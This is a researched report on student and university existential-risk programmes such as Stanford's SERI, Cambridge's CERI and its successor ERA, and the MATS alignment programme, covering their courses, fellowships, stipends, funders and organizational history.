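# Student and University Existential-Risk Initiatives and the Organizations That Support Them

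## What these initiatives are and how a student passes through one

University existential-risk initiatives are programmes that bring students, and sometimes recent graduates, into research on dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Professors started some and students started others, often from campus groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The main activity is usually a paid research fellowship of 8 to 12 weeks, in which each participant carries out a project with advice from an experienced researcher. The initiatives also run courses, reading groups and talks. The best-known examples in the English-speaking world are at Stanford, Cambridge and Chicago, and most initiatives depend on a handful of charities and funders.

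### The risks in question

The usual starting point is the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this definition, a risk is existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or severely and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. The second part covers catastrophes that people survive, such as a collapse of civilization with no recovery.

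Global catastrophic risk is a looser term. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) report in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that it commonly means the risk that a significant fraction of all humans die or that well-being falls significantly across the world. A pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity would qualify, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild. The United States Congress defined the terms differently in 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, existential risk means only the potential for human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that could significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale.

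The programmes rarely distinguish between the two terms. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which houses the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), uses them as synonyms. CISAC's call for summer 2026, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, lists the four dangers that most of these programmes have covered: nuclear war, pandemics, hostile or uncontrolled AI, and environmental change so severe that a thriving civilization could not survive it. The University of Chicago's 2025 fellowship had a similar list, which included climate change mainly as a "risk multiplier" that drives migration. ERA, an independent fellowship in Cambridge, England, now accepts only projects on AI.

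How a programme defines catastrophic risk determines which projects it will fund. In spring 2020, while universities were shut, Stanford's course on human extinction still did not count COVID-19 as a global catastrophic risk. *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (The Stanford Daily, 2020) quotes Stephen Luby, the epidemiologist who co-taught the course, on much worse disasters that would leave humanity largely illiterate, "with no hope of recovery". Under the looser definition, based on a significant loss of well-being worldwide, COVID-19 could reasonably have counted.

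### The gap the founders saw

Luby and his co-teacher Paul Edwards, a scholar of climate change and of computing in nuclear war, first taught that course in 2019, and the level of interest surprised them. By its second year it had about 100 students. But students who finished it and wanted to go further had few other courses to take, few people to supervise a project and no obvious first job.

*Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says there was no pipeline into work on existential risks. Few organizations worked on these risks, and academic careers did little to reward people who wanted to join them. It cites the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who explained that academic disciplines tend to regard very applied work as intellectually undemanding, so doctoral students often put it off until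 later in their careers. Founders Pledge argued that a prestigious postdoctoral post might persuade them to start sooner.

Some independent evidence suggests that the field was small. Jehn and colleagues searched a large open catalogue of research for every document mentioning either term and found 3,437. After they filtered these for relevance, the yearly count rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Most of the work came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small set of authors wrote much of it. A student at an ordinary university would therefore have had trouble finding a supervisor who published on existential risk under that name.

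Jehn and colleagues point out that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses terms such as "existential risk". Many epidemiologists study pandemics and many political scientists study nuclear deterrence, but supervision was scarce for students who wanted to study the worst case in particular. In its 2026 call for applicants on AI risk, ERA still describes "only a handful of mentors and organisations", although it is recruiting and so has a reason to stress the shortage.

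### One student's route

A second-year biology student at Stanford who has never heard the phrase "existential risk" might take Luby and Edwards's course because it fits her timetable. The next term she could join a reading group. SERI has run groups on biosecurity, AI safety, the social sciences and *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. At this stage she learns about the subject, including roughly which questions other people have already answered, without committing herself to anything.

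In its advice to summer applicants, SERI asked for a proposal of under 500 words with four parts: a research question, a method for answering it, an argument that answering it would help reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts about the plan. Many first attempts fail on the third part. SERI considered the effects of climate change on health in California outside its scope, but would accept a question about the worst outcomes that climate models imply for solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). It advised against "What government policies would best reduce risks of pandemics?" because nobody can answer that in ten weeks.

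So the student has to narrow her worry about pandemics to a research question she can finish investigating, and she will have done this even if she gets no further. One of SERI's examples of a good project, writing design specifications for DNA screening to lower the chance that someone releases a synthetic pandemic agent, would suit her. SERI also told applicants to think about who would use the findings, in what decision, and how the work would reach that person.

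Getting in is competitive. For its first summer, in 2020, SERI had money for 10 to 20 projects at $7,500 each, and the student organizer Kuhan Jeyapragasan described scores of detailed applications. The Stanford Daily reported that funding them all would have taken millions of dollars, which seems inconsistent with "scores" of applications, since a hundred stipends would total $750,000. CISAC's listing for summer 2026 showed 164 active applications.

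ERA's application form consists mainly of short essays and takes about two hours, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. About the top 20 per cent of applicants get a first interview, and the most promising of those get a second, shorter one while staff contact their references. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of 30 to 35 fellows for the winter 2027 round and describes formal research experience as helpful but not required. Applicants still need references, which is awkward for newcomers because a good reference is one of the main things they hope to gain from the fellowship.

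Students also have a mentor, an experienced researcher who advises on the content of the project, usually once a week. SERI's first applicants had to find a mentor before they applied, which presumably favoured students who already knew a professor or were bold enough to write to one. ERA chooses a mentor for each fellow after admission and does not guarantee a particular person, an arrangement that requires a wide network and staff with time to use it. ERA's mentors are outside experts who hold an hour-long call with their fellow each week, advise on where to publish and can make introductions to possible collaborators. ERA also gives each fellow a research manager, a member of staff who helps them plan and keep to schedule.

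For the next ten weeks the project is her full-time occupation. She lives on a stipend, a fixed payment for living costs as distinct from a wage. The sums are modest and fairly similar:

| Programme and round | Length | Stipend |
|---|---|---|
| SERI, summer 2026 | 10 weeks | $8,000 |
| Chicago, summer 2025 | 10 weeks | $7,500 with free housing and a meal plan, or $9,500 without |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000, plus travel, visa support and meals in working hours |

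Much of a fellowship's value may come from outside the fellow's project. SERI gives its fellows a shared workspace and weekly seminars with researchers. During its eight-week programme in 2025, ERA hosted more than 30 speakers and ran more than 15 workshops, or roughly four talks and two workshops a week. That schedule takes a lot of time from a fellow trying to finish a paper, but it makes more sense if one sees the fellowship as a way to meet people who might later hire her.

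The fellowship also tests whether the work suits our student. After ten weeks she knows whether she likes spending whole days on DNA screening, and her mentor has a fair idea of whether she is good at it. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice for an earlier ERA round, lists testing one's fit for a career among the program's purposes, along with building skills. SERI's fellows finish by producing a poster and giving a presentation. ERA's fellows present at a symposium and submit written work, which may be a policy brief, a technical report or documented code.

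Afterwards, she might apply for a job at a research organization with a letter from her mentor. ERA also writes letters for its alumni, and offers its top fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more. She might start a doctorate, which could eventually lead to a post such as the SERI postdoctoral fellowships that Stanford University advertised for September 2023. Or she might go to medical school as she had always planned. Some participants can be expected to find that they do not fit, since the programme exists partly to test this, and they lose less time by finding out in one summer than in the third year of a PhD.

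It is much easier to establish how the route operates than how often it leads to work on these risks. Founders Pledge recommended SERI but acknowledged that an undergraduate might have no effect on the world for many years, and that the programme might be one of many influences on her.

### Inside a university, beside it, or independent

Our student would hardly notice who employs the staff and signs the payments, but the programme's managers think about it constantly. A programme inside a university, such as SERI, has the use of the university's name, rooms and professors, but must follow its rules on hiring and pay. Admission can also be narrower. CISAC's 2026 fellowship, for example, is open only to Stanford students.

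Universities also charge for hosting initiatives by taking a share of a grant, called indirect costs or overhead, for buildings and administration. If a university added a hypothetical 25 per cent to direct costs, a programme that needed $100,000 for stipends would have to raise $125,000.

Some programmes therefore stay at their universities and let an outside charity handle part of the money. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this field, recommended a $210,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that serves university research groups, for stipends on SERI's summer fellowship. That would have covered 28 stipends at the 2020 rate. The grant text appears in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles such records. Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory had a similar arrangement in 2025. Longterm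 Wiki's *University of Chicago* entry lists two grants totalling $380,800 for one summer fellowship, with about $245,000 for the university and, by subtraction, about $136,000 for BERI.

BERI is the standard example of a support organization, which hires, buys, pays and handles paperwork for research groups without directing their research. The argument for having one is mainly that it is faster. When a Berkeley research centre held a workshop at short notice and outside working hours, university staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator (BERI 2017). Open Philanthropy has described BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Both organizations have a stake in the model, but the workshop is a specific case that a university employee confirmed.

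A fully independent programme runs without a university's administration, so it has to handle payroll and immigration itself. ERA, for example, has its own office in central Cambridge, sponsors its fellows' visas and is open to anyone aged 18 or over, from any institution or none.

A young programme may have no legal entity of its own, so it cannot sign a lease or accept a grant. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and spends money on the programme's behalf. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, a library consortium that works this way, explains in *What is fiscal sponsorship and why has BHL adopted it?* that the sponsor can employ staff, manage grants and receive tax-deductible donations for the project. Despite the name, the sponsor does not supply the money, and the project still has to raise its own. Not every group that uses a support organization needs a sponsor,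 because a laboratory inside a university is already part of a legal entity.

### Who pays

Three grant-makers appear throughout this history. The largest is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommended $1.5 million over two years for student education at SERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* entry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has distributed $141 million since 2019, also according to Longterm Wiki. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from the effective altruism community, is far smaller and has tended to fund projects early. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) reports that BERI's founder asked for $50,000 and that the fund's first grant to BERI was $14,838, all the money the fund had at the time. The fund's manager said he made the grant partly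 because he knew the founder and believed the founder could make the project happen.

Funding is very concentrated. By June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* page, SERI had received over $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied roughly nine tenths of the total. Its share drops to about four fifths if the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $333,000, as Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* entry states, but the site flags that entry as needing attention. BERI relied most on Tallinn, who had given it over $7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page. Open Philanthropy had given over $3.3 million, and the Survival and Flourishing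 Fund, which Tallinn largely funds, had given over $1.6 million.

Even outside endorsements tend to depend on the same few people. When Founders Pledge recommended SERI to its donors, it relied on research by Open Philanthropy, which had already funded SERI and had also made grants to Founders Pledge, as the charity disclosed. A programme that loses the support of one or two grant-makers has few others to approach, and these funders' priorities have moved towards AI. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 86 per cent of $34.33 million went to AI safety. Open Philanthropy made its 2025 Chicago grants through a call for work on risks from transformative AI, although the fellowship they funded also accepted students who wanted to study pathogens and nuclear weapons.

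## Stanford: a professor-led initiative and the programme that left it

Open Philanthropy has provided most of SERI's funding, but the initiative developed from an earlier course. Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, near an air command base that he thought was especially vulnerable to Soviet missiles, and he kept thinking about human extinction as he became an epidemiologist. In the summer of 2017, he emailed Edwards, a new Stanford hire he had never met, to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards accepted within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020).

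### The course

The class, THINK 65 or "Preventing Human Extinction", first ran in spring 2019. Luby and Edwards expected 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). That number may overstate students' interest in extinction. THINK 65 was part of Thinking Matters, a set of courses for first-year students, and it satisfied two of Stanford's breadth requirements, so some students probably took it to meet a requirement. But the professors presumably knew this when they guessed 40, and enrolment was still more than double their guess.

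*Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020) describes the plan for the course's second year, with two lectures and two discussion classes a week, all online because of COVID-19. The course opened with "wicked problems", which have no easy or permanent solution. Luby then taught pandemics, Edwards taught nuclear war and the environment, and Luby returned to teach artificial intelligence. Students read how Canadian researchers had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 from mail-order DNA. This helps to explain why both instructors thought an engineered disease was more likely than COVID-19 to threaten humanity's existence. On nuclear war, students studied a timeline of accidents that had nearly started one and worked through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both sides end up worse off when each follows its own interest.

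Between the classes on AI, Luby gave a lecture on why people do not take extinction seriously. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind (the availability bias), so they underestimate one like nuclear winter, which nobody has lived through. They also favour the near future and tend towards optimism. The instructors tried to counter these biases with fiction, including Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" and a story by David Mitchell. Luby also warned students against the "silver bullet" of the hero film, in which one person fixes everything with one shot. He preferred "silver buckshot", meaning many partial remedies at once.

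Written work, all for a single term-long project, made up 60 per cent of the grade. Students first described a threat and then looked at how to reduce it. Henry Bradley, for example, worked on a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and Zixian Ma on whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could cause human extinction. SERI later asked its fellowship applicants for something similar.

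During the pandemic, the instructors added some discussion of pandemics but otherwise kept to their teaching plan. Edwards used the lockdowns mainly to make a point about climate. He wrote that global carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by only 5 to 8 per cent even though so many people had changed their behaviour, and concluded that the necessary cuts would have to come from changes in infrastructure.

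The class also led to a new track in Stanford's degree in science, technology and society (STS), called "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions". Edwards described the track as broader than the class, since students could use it to study events that need not threaten the whole species, such as a large Bay Area earthquake or a campaign of genocide. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* now lists the class under a new code, COLLEGE 107.

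### From a class to an initiative

In May 2020 Luby told The Stanford Daily that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had contacted the professors after the first year of the course, and that Open Philanthropy had also contacted Luby. The newspaper later corrected its article to say that Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who was president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism, had not linked the professors to Open Philanthropy's funding. The students and the funder therefore seem to have approached Luby separately.

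In December 2019, before SERI was announced, Open Philanthropy recommended a $250,000 grant to Stanford to support student education about global catastrophic risks (*Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*). SERI launched on 15 May 2020 as an alliance of the STS programme, CISAC, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community. It is based at CISAC, part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and Luby and Edwards became its co-leaders.

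SERI is professor-led in that two senior academics are responsible for it, but students did much of the early work. By June 2020 it had around 20 undergraduates, some of them former THINK 65 students and others members of Stanford Effective Altruism. Their first task was to design the summer programme. Amy Dunphy, one of the students, said SERI aimed to build a community of people who approach the problem from many angles and enjoy spending time together. Such friendships can help a student stay in an unusual field, but they can also make it harder to leave or disagree. Journalists later criticized how AI safety groups recruited students at Stanford.

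In an article from the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, Luby gives a more general reason for doing this work at a university. He argues that governments tend to be short-sighted, non-governmental organizations have limited resources and corporations have no incentive to protect humanity, while a university has experts in many fields and a supply of young people with fresh ideas. He seems right about expertise, but SERI soon came to rely on an outside charity to pay its students.

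Open Philanthropy followed with its main grant, $1.5 million over two years, which Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* dates to January 2021. (Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.) According to Open Philanthropy, Luby and Edwards planned to spend the money on student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $630,000 for general support, which SERI could spend more freely. With the first $250,000, these grants total $2.38 million. Open Philanthropy also paid for two of SERI's summer fellowships through BERI.

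### The summer fellowship

SERI ran its first fellowship online from 22 June to 28 August 2020, for Stanford students only. The Stanford Daily reported in May that applicants needed to find their own mentors, but in June it reported that SERI matched them with mentors who had experience of the relevant risk. Some fellows may have found their own mentors while SERI matched others.

The next round was much more open. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2021) invited applications worldwide for a ten-week online programme and noted that junior researchers had few other places to apply that summer. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, took no applications in 2021 for its *Summer Research Fellowship*, a six-week programme in which each fellow was expected to write something like a research article. Researchers from the institute offered to help run SERI's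 programme instead. Open Philanthropy's $210,000 grant to BERI paid for the stipends.

In 2022 SERI moved the fellowship to Berkeley and held it in person. Anyone could apply, although SERI mainly wanted undergraduate and graduate students. SERI's *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) lists projects on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk, climate change and field building, which means bringing more people and institutions into a field. International applicants could join only remotely, because SERI could not help them get visas. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 to BERI for this round, nearly twice the previous year's sum (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*).

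Sometime between that summer and the 2025 round, SERI closed the fellowship to outsiders again. In its 2025 call, *SERI Summer Fellowship*, it described the fellowship as "currently only open to Stanford students". The 2026 round had the same restriction, and SERI gave no reason in either call.

The earlier rounds suggest some possible reasons. In both open summers, the fellowship took place away from the Stanford campus, and Open Philanthropy's money for it went to BERI. The 2026 fellows had to be on campus full time. Some outsiders would have needed housing and visas on those terms, and SERI had already said it could not help with visas. Students elsewhere also had more alternatives by 2025 than in 2021, including Chicago's fellowship and ERA's. These reasons are guesses, and a smaller budget would explain the change just as well.

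In its 2026 listing, CISAC invited applications from first-year through master's students, including final-year undergraduates who planned to stay on for a master's degree. The fellows' workspace was in Encina Hall, the campus building that houses CISAC.

The stipend has not kept up with inflation. SERI offered $7,500 in 2020 and $8,000 in 2026, an increase of just under 7 per cent, but the official US consumer price index rose by about 25 per cent between June 2020 and June 2025. At mid-2025 prices, $8,000 is worth about $6,400 in 2020 money, a cut of around 15 per cent, and any inflation since then would make the cut larger. The first fellows could also save money by working from their parents' homes, whereas the 2026 fellows had to live near a campus in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

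### What the fellows worked on

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* features nine projects from the Oxford collaboration. One was on nutrition in "abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios", in which, for example, soot from a nuclear war or ash from a huge volcanic eruption blocks the sun and ordinary crops fail. The project looked for feasible, balanced diets made from resilient foods, which people could still produce under those conditions. Even survivors with enough calories could fall ill from a lack of vitamins. The project is a good example of what SERI meant by focusing on the worst case.

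A second project modelled a global outbreak of a hypothetical form of H5N1 bird flu that passes from person to person. The real virus has killed many of the people known to have caught it but has rarely spread between people. Such a model can estimate how fast a pandemic would grow if the virus began to spread this way, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about transmission and how deadly the new strain would be.

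The third example is *Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races*, whose title states its conclusion. In a technology race, each country may neglect safety because it fears that a rival will develop the technology first. An ordinary treaty against this is hard to enforce because no world government can punish a country for breaking it. In theory, a self-enforcing treaty avoids this problem because its terms give each party an interest in complying as long as the others do. How much this helps in practice would depend on whether countries could detect cheating, which is difficult when the technology is software.

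Other projects were harder to connect to catastrophe. "Novel Ecosystems: The New Normal and Management Approaches" sounds like ordinary ecology, and a reader would need to see the argument before counting it as work on existential risk. SERI's test, that a project should help reduce these risks, is hard to apply to ten weeks of undergraduate work. The projects in the collection also varied in method. Two were technical work in machine learning, another examined how China makes AI policy, and another studied nationalism, the media and public opinion in India as factors in nuclear risk.

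The mix of subjects may have shifted early on. Jeyapragasan said in 2020 that climate change was the most popular subject among the first applicants, but none of the featured 2021 projects has climate in its title. The two groups differ, since the 2020 applicants were all from Stanford and the 2021 projects are ones that SERI accepted and chose to display. SERI's advice may also have put off applicants interested in the more likely effects of climate change.

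### Founders Pledge's case for SERI

SERI was about a year old when Founders Pledge recommended it to donors in 2021. Founders Pledge argued that a gift to such a young organization could have an outsized effect on what it became. It also thought the location mattered, because administrators at leading universities look at what their peers are doing when they decide what to fund, so a success at Stanford could encourage other universities to start something similar. CISAC had strong links with government. Its previous co-director, Colin Kahl, was then a senior official at the US Department of Defense, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship.

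Rice's career is weak evidence for a summer programme. CISAC had given fellowships for decades to people already committed to international security, and one fellow's great success is little guide to what a typical undergraduate will do after a ten-week programme. Founders Pledge also cited the speakers at SERI's first conference as evidence that SERI could bring important people together. They do show this, but a donor would also want to know what the students who attended did afterwards.

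Founders Pledge proposed that new money fund a postdoctoral fellow and part of Edwards's salary, at about $100,000 a year each. Edwards was an emeritus professor at the University of Michigan and a lead author for the UN's climate panel, but he did not have a tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts supported his work. SERI could therefore lose one of its two leaders if donors lost interest, which was a weakness because its appeal to donors rested partly on Stanford's permanence.

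Besides the wait for results, Founders Pledge acknowledged that SERI had no long track record, which made it riskier than an established institute, and that effects spread thinly over many people would be difficult to measure. It called it only "plausible" that SERI could persuade students to devote all or part of their careers to these risks. These doubts seem to me more serious than the charity allowed. If a programme's benefits take decades to appear, a donor deciding after two years whether to renew a grant has almost nothing to go on except attendance, the quality of the projects and what the students say they intend to do.

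A Stanford STS newsletter, apparently from late 2022, introduces SERI's postdoctoral fellow, a political theorist who compared nuclear weapons, ecological collapse and AI as threats to human survival. It also introduces a research scholar, the futurist Trond Undheim. SERI's postdoctoral fellows choose their own research within AI, biological, nuclear or extreme climate risks, supervised by a faculty member. They also teach courses on reducing existential risk, which helps ease the shortage of follow-on courses.

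### Conferences and publications

SERI held its first large conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. Open Philanthropy agreed to reimburse SERI up to $24,000 for copies of Ord's *The Precipice* to give attendees. Good Ventures lists the same grant at $9,931, so SERI presumably gave away fewer books than planned.

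SERI later published volumes of proceedings from its 2023 and 2024 conferences. The 2023 volume, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, reflects an interest in how one disaster can set off or worsen another. For instance, a war might damage food supplies, and the shortage might then bring down governments that could have contained an epidemic. SERI's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* and its narratives and videos of extinction scenarios for 2075 belong to the same line of work.

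Several papers in *Existential Risks*, the Luby Lab's selected bibliography, are on this theme. Undheim and a co-author wrote one on scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets. Others are about language models in military decisions, including *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). The bibliography would be a poor measure of SERI's output, because it also includes the laboratory's wider work on global health, such as a study of flooding and adolescent mental health in Bangladesh, which has no obvious connection with extinction.

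After a symposium in 2025, SERI held the next one at Stanford on 3 April 2026. In-person registration filled up, as CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* shows, although people could also attend online or try to walk in on the day. The title was "Emerging Technologies and Existential Risk", which might suggest a day about AI. The programme from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative was broader:

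| Subject | Sessions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Russell's opening talk; AI and geopolitics; AI's effects on society | 2 hours |
| Nuclear and other strategic weapons | The changing threat from weapons of mass destruction; public perception of strategic risks | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Biological risks | The politics and economics of biodefence; practical solutions | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Climate and energy | Technology, energy and the environment | 30 minutes |

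The division is approximate, because a session on weapons of mass destruction can cover biological weapons too, and Russell's talk was on emerging technologies in general. AI had the largest share of the five and a quarter hours of talks, but well under half. Climate had a single half-hour session, with Mark Jacobson, a Stanford engineer. Kahl, who had returned to Stanford from the Pentagon, spoke about AI and geopolitics. Gottemoeller and Russell had also taken part in the 2021 conference. Students presented posters over lunch while campus clubs ran tables.

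A symposium on all four risks suits a research centre on international security, where experts on nuclear weapons work nearby, but is less suited to a student who has already decided to become an AI researcher. The largest programme SERI started was built for such students, and by 2026 it had been independent for about three years.

### MATS

MATS began as the SERI ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars programme. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The programme placed people who wanted to research this problem under an established researcher for about two months. Its format was similar to that of SERI's summer fellowship, but it covered only alignment.

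The first cohort started in late 2021. Open Philanthropy's description of the funding lists three recommended grants to BERI, totalling $195,000, and dates them to November 2021. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) announced the second cohort, a summer 2022 programme in Berkeley with mentors including Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth. None of the named mentors was a Stanford professor. They worked at AI companies, at small research organizations or on their own, and many such researchers lived around Berkeley.

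Open Philanthropy paid for the programme through BERI and, from the third cohort, also through AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people to enter the field:

| Cohort | Date of funding | To BERI | To AI Safety Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2021 | $195,000 | none listed |
| Second | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | none listed |
| Third | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
| Fourth | after November 2022 | $428,942 | a separate grant |

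Open Philanthropy revised the amount for the second cohort in January 2023, so the table has the final figure. The grants to BERI and AI Safety Support for the third cohort total about $3.59 million, so funding rose roughly eighteenfold from the first cohort to the third, within a year. BERI's share dropped for the fourth cohort, but Open Philanthropy made another grant to AI Safety Support for that cohort, so the drop does not mean that the programme shrank.

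By that point MATS had outgrown its parent financially, with its third cohort alone receiving more than twice as much as SERI's main two-year grant. Open Philanthropy funded SERI to educate students about global catastrophic risks and build a community around them, but funded MATS under its programme on risks from advanced AI. MATS could therefore grow with the funder's interest in AI, while SERI's budget for a course, a fellowship and conferences on four subjects would not necessarily grow with it.

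MATS was independent by summer 2023 and dropped SERI from its name, although Open Philanthropy still called it SERI's programme in the grant for the fourth cohort. Open Philanthropy did not explain the separation in any of these grant descriptions, but there are several possible reasons. The programme was in Berkeley, its mentors came from outside Stanford and other charities handled its money, so it made little use of the university. An initiative run by an epidemiologist and a historian of computing was also an odd supervisor for a multimillion-dollar programme in machine learning. If something had gone wrong, Stanford's name would have been attached to a programme it did not really control.

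SERI may still have mattered a good deal at the start. A new programme with no university behind it would have found it harder to get BERI's help. Stanford's name probably also reassured applicants when the programme had no alumni. Both advantages faded quickly. By late 2022 MATS had a second charity willing to receive its grants, as well as former scholars, whom it later surveyed about their careers.

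## Cambridge: from student initiative to independent fellowship

At Cambridge, as at Stanford, a research fellowship outgrew the initiative that started it, but the Cambridge founder was a student. Nandini Shiralkar set up the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021 while studying engineering, and CERI ran its first fellowship that summer. By late 2026 the fellowship, now called ERA, listed 16 research managers and a programmes team of 11, and it had dropped most of the risks that CERI used to cover.

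### The first summers

ERA's first round, in 2021, probably had little more than a dozen fellows. ERA expected to have supported over 60 by the end of summer 2023, including 24 each in the summers of 2022 and 2023.

For 2022, CERI offered ten weeks in Cambridge with a stipend of £5,600, a free college room, food and travel. It particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply, and they made up more than 60 per cent of the fellows. It also paid mentors. CERI's *Mentor Interest Form* offered £40 an hour, so ten weekly one-hour calls would have cost about £400 per fellow.

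CERI had streams for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change. *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022) introduced a fifth, for projects that did not fit the others. Several researchers at the University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mentored CERI's fellows. Two of the 2022 fellows, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, worked on DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for sequences that could help someone rebuild a pathogen. *CERI Fellows 2022* (CSER, 2022) explains that synthesis is getting faster and cheaper, which helps vaccine makers but could also help someone bring back smallpox. Delaney later became a research manager at ERA.

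About 650 people applied for the 24 places, according to a commenter on Shiralkar's *Announcing ERA* (2022) who took the figure from an earlier post about the summer programmes. That is an acceptance rate of under 4 per cent. The commenter thought the long application form wasted people's time. If the weakest fifth of applicants spent an hour each, they would have lost 130 hours in total and received no feedback. She knew people who had spent more than five hours.

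Moritz von Knebel, who had been accepted, replied that having to turn a vague idea into a proposal was worth the time even for applicants who were rejected, though he admitted he might be biased. Shiralkar said several applicants had told her they learned something. This is weak evidence about the other 600, because people who enjoyed the form are more likely to say so than people who regretted filling it in. But it suggests that the form taught some applicants something, which was one of its purposes.

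The round ended with a symposium on 5 September 2022. In *CERI Research Symposium Presentations* (2022), Aldred wrote that the organizers were evaluating their impact and considering their long-term strategy.

### Leaving the student group

In December 2022 Shiralkar announced that a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would run the fellowship. CERI would go back to being a student group with local projects such as HackX. The split followed an existing division, since students already ran some of CERI's projects on their own, while the fellowship also relied on full-time staff.

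Shiralkar said CERI was renamed because people kept confusing it with SERI, BERI, the Swiss CHERI and a group called LERI. One reader replied that he would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige, which he thought people in effective altruism tend to underrate. She answered that the organization might want to run a programme in another city. The 2023 round was still called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

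ERA is not part of the University of Cambridge. It hires its own staff, receives grants in its own name and gives fellows desks in its own office. Its list of what fellows receive does not include a university affiliation. ERA's *Join the Team*, a recruitment pack from September 2025, claims only "strong ties" to the University. These are mainly partnerships with its research groups and mentors who work there. Still, it is easy to see why people think ERA belongs to the University. ERA's *AI Research Managers*, a job notice on Effective Altruism New Zealand's website, describes a fellowship "at the University of Cambridge", and a university data-science centre advertised the summer 2026 round.

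In 2023 ERA was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, so it did not need a legal entity of its own. By June 2026 it seems to have become a separate organization, probably a charity. That month it advertised for a director of operations who would prepare papers for its board, keep it within charity law and manage its licence to sponsor visas, and the job site labelled it a "Registered Charity". However, ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy* gives no company or charity number to confirm this.

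The team page still lists Shiralkar as founder. Jonathan Dannevig, a former consultant and UN policy officer, is programme director, and Marcus Norton, who trained as a lawyer, works in operations.

### What worked and failed in 2023

The first round under the new name lasted eight weeks. Afterwards Shiralkar and her colleague Gideon Futerman published a review for ERA that is unusually frank about what went wrong.

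The two-day opening workshop went well. Fellows covered the field's main ideas and methods, mostly with CSER researchers. Those who had never studied them caught up quickly, and the workshop led some fellows to change their research questions. The speakers disagreed openly, and some were critical of effective altruism. Staff told fellows that there was no "Official ERA line" on most questions and asked them to say if they felt pressure to agree. Many fellows rated their contact with one another as the most important part of the summer.

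On average, the fellows rated the knowledge they had gained 8.4 out of 10, the events 7.7 and the research skills they had gained 7.1. The organizers thought they had been rather unsuccessful at teaching research methods, partly because a project on the theory of AI agents and one on treaties need different skills. They also announced events too late, and one fellow rated the events 9 for quality but 2 for organization.

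The plan was to shift from teaching to networking over the weeks, but this hardly happened. Fellows wanted more time for their projects, and many of the people they might have met were on holiday in August. There were already 34 speaker events, more than four a week.

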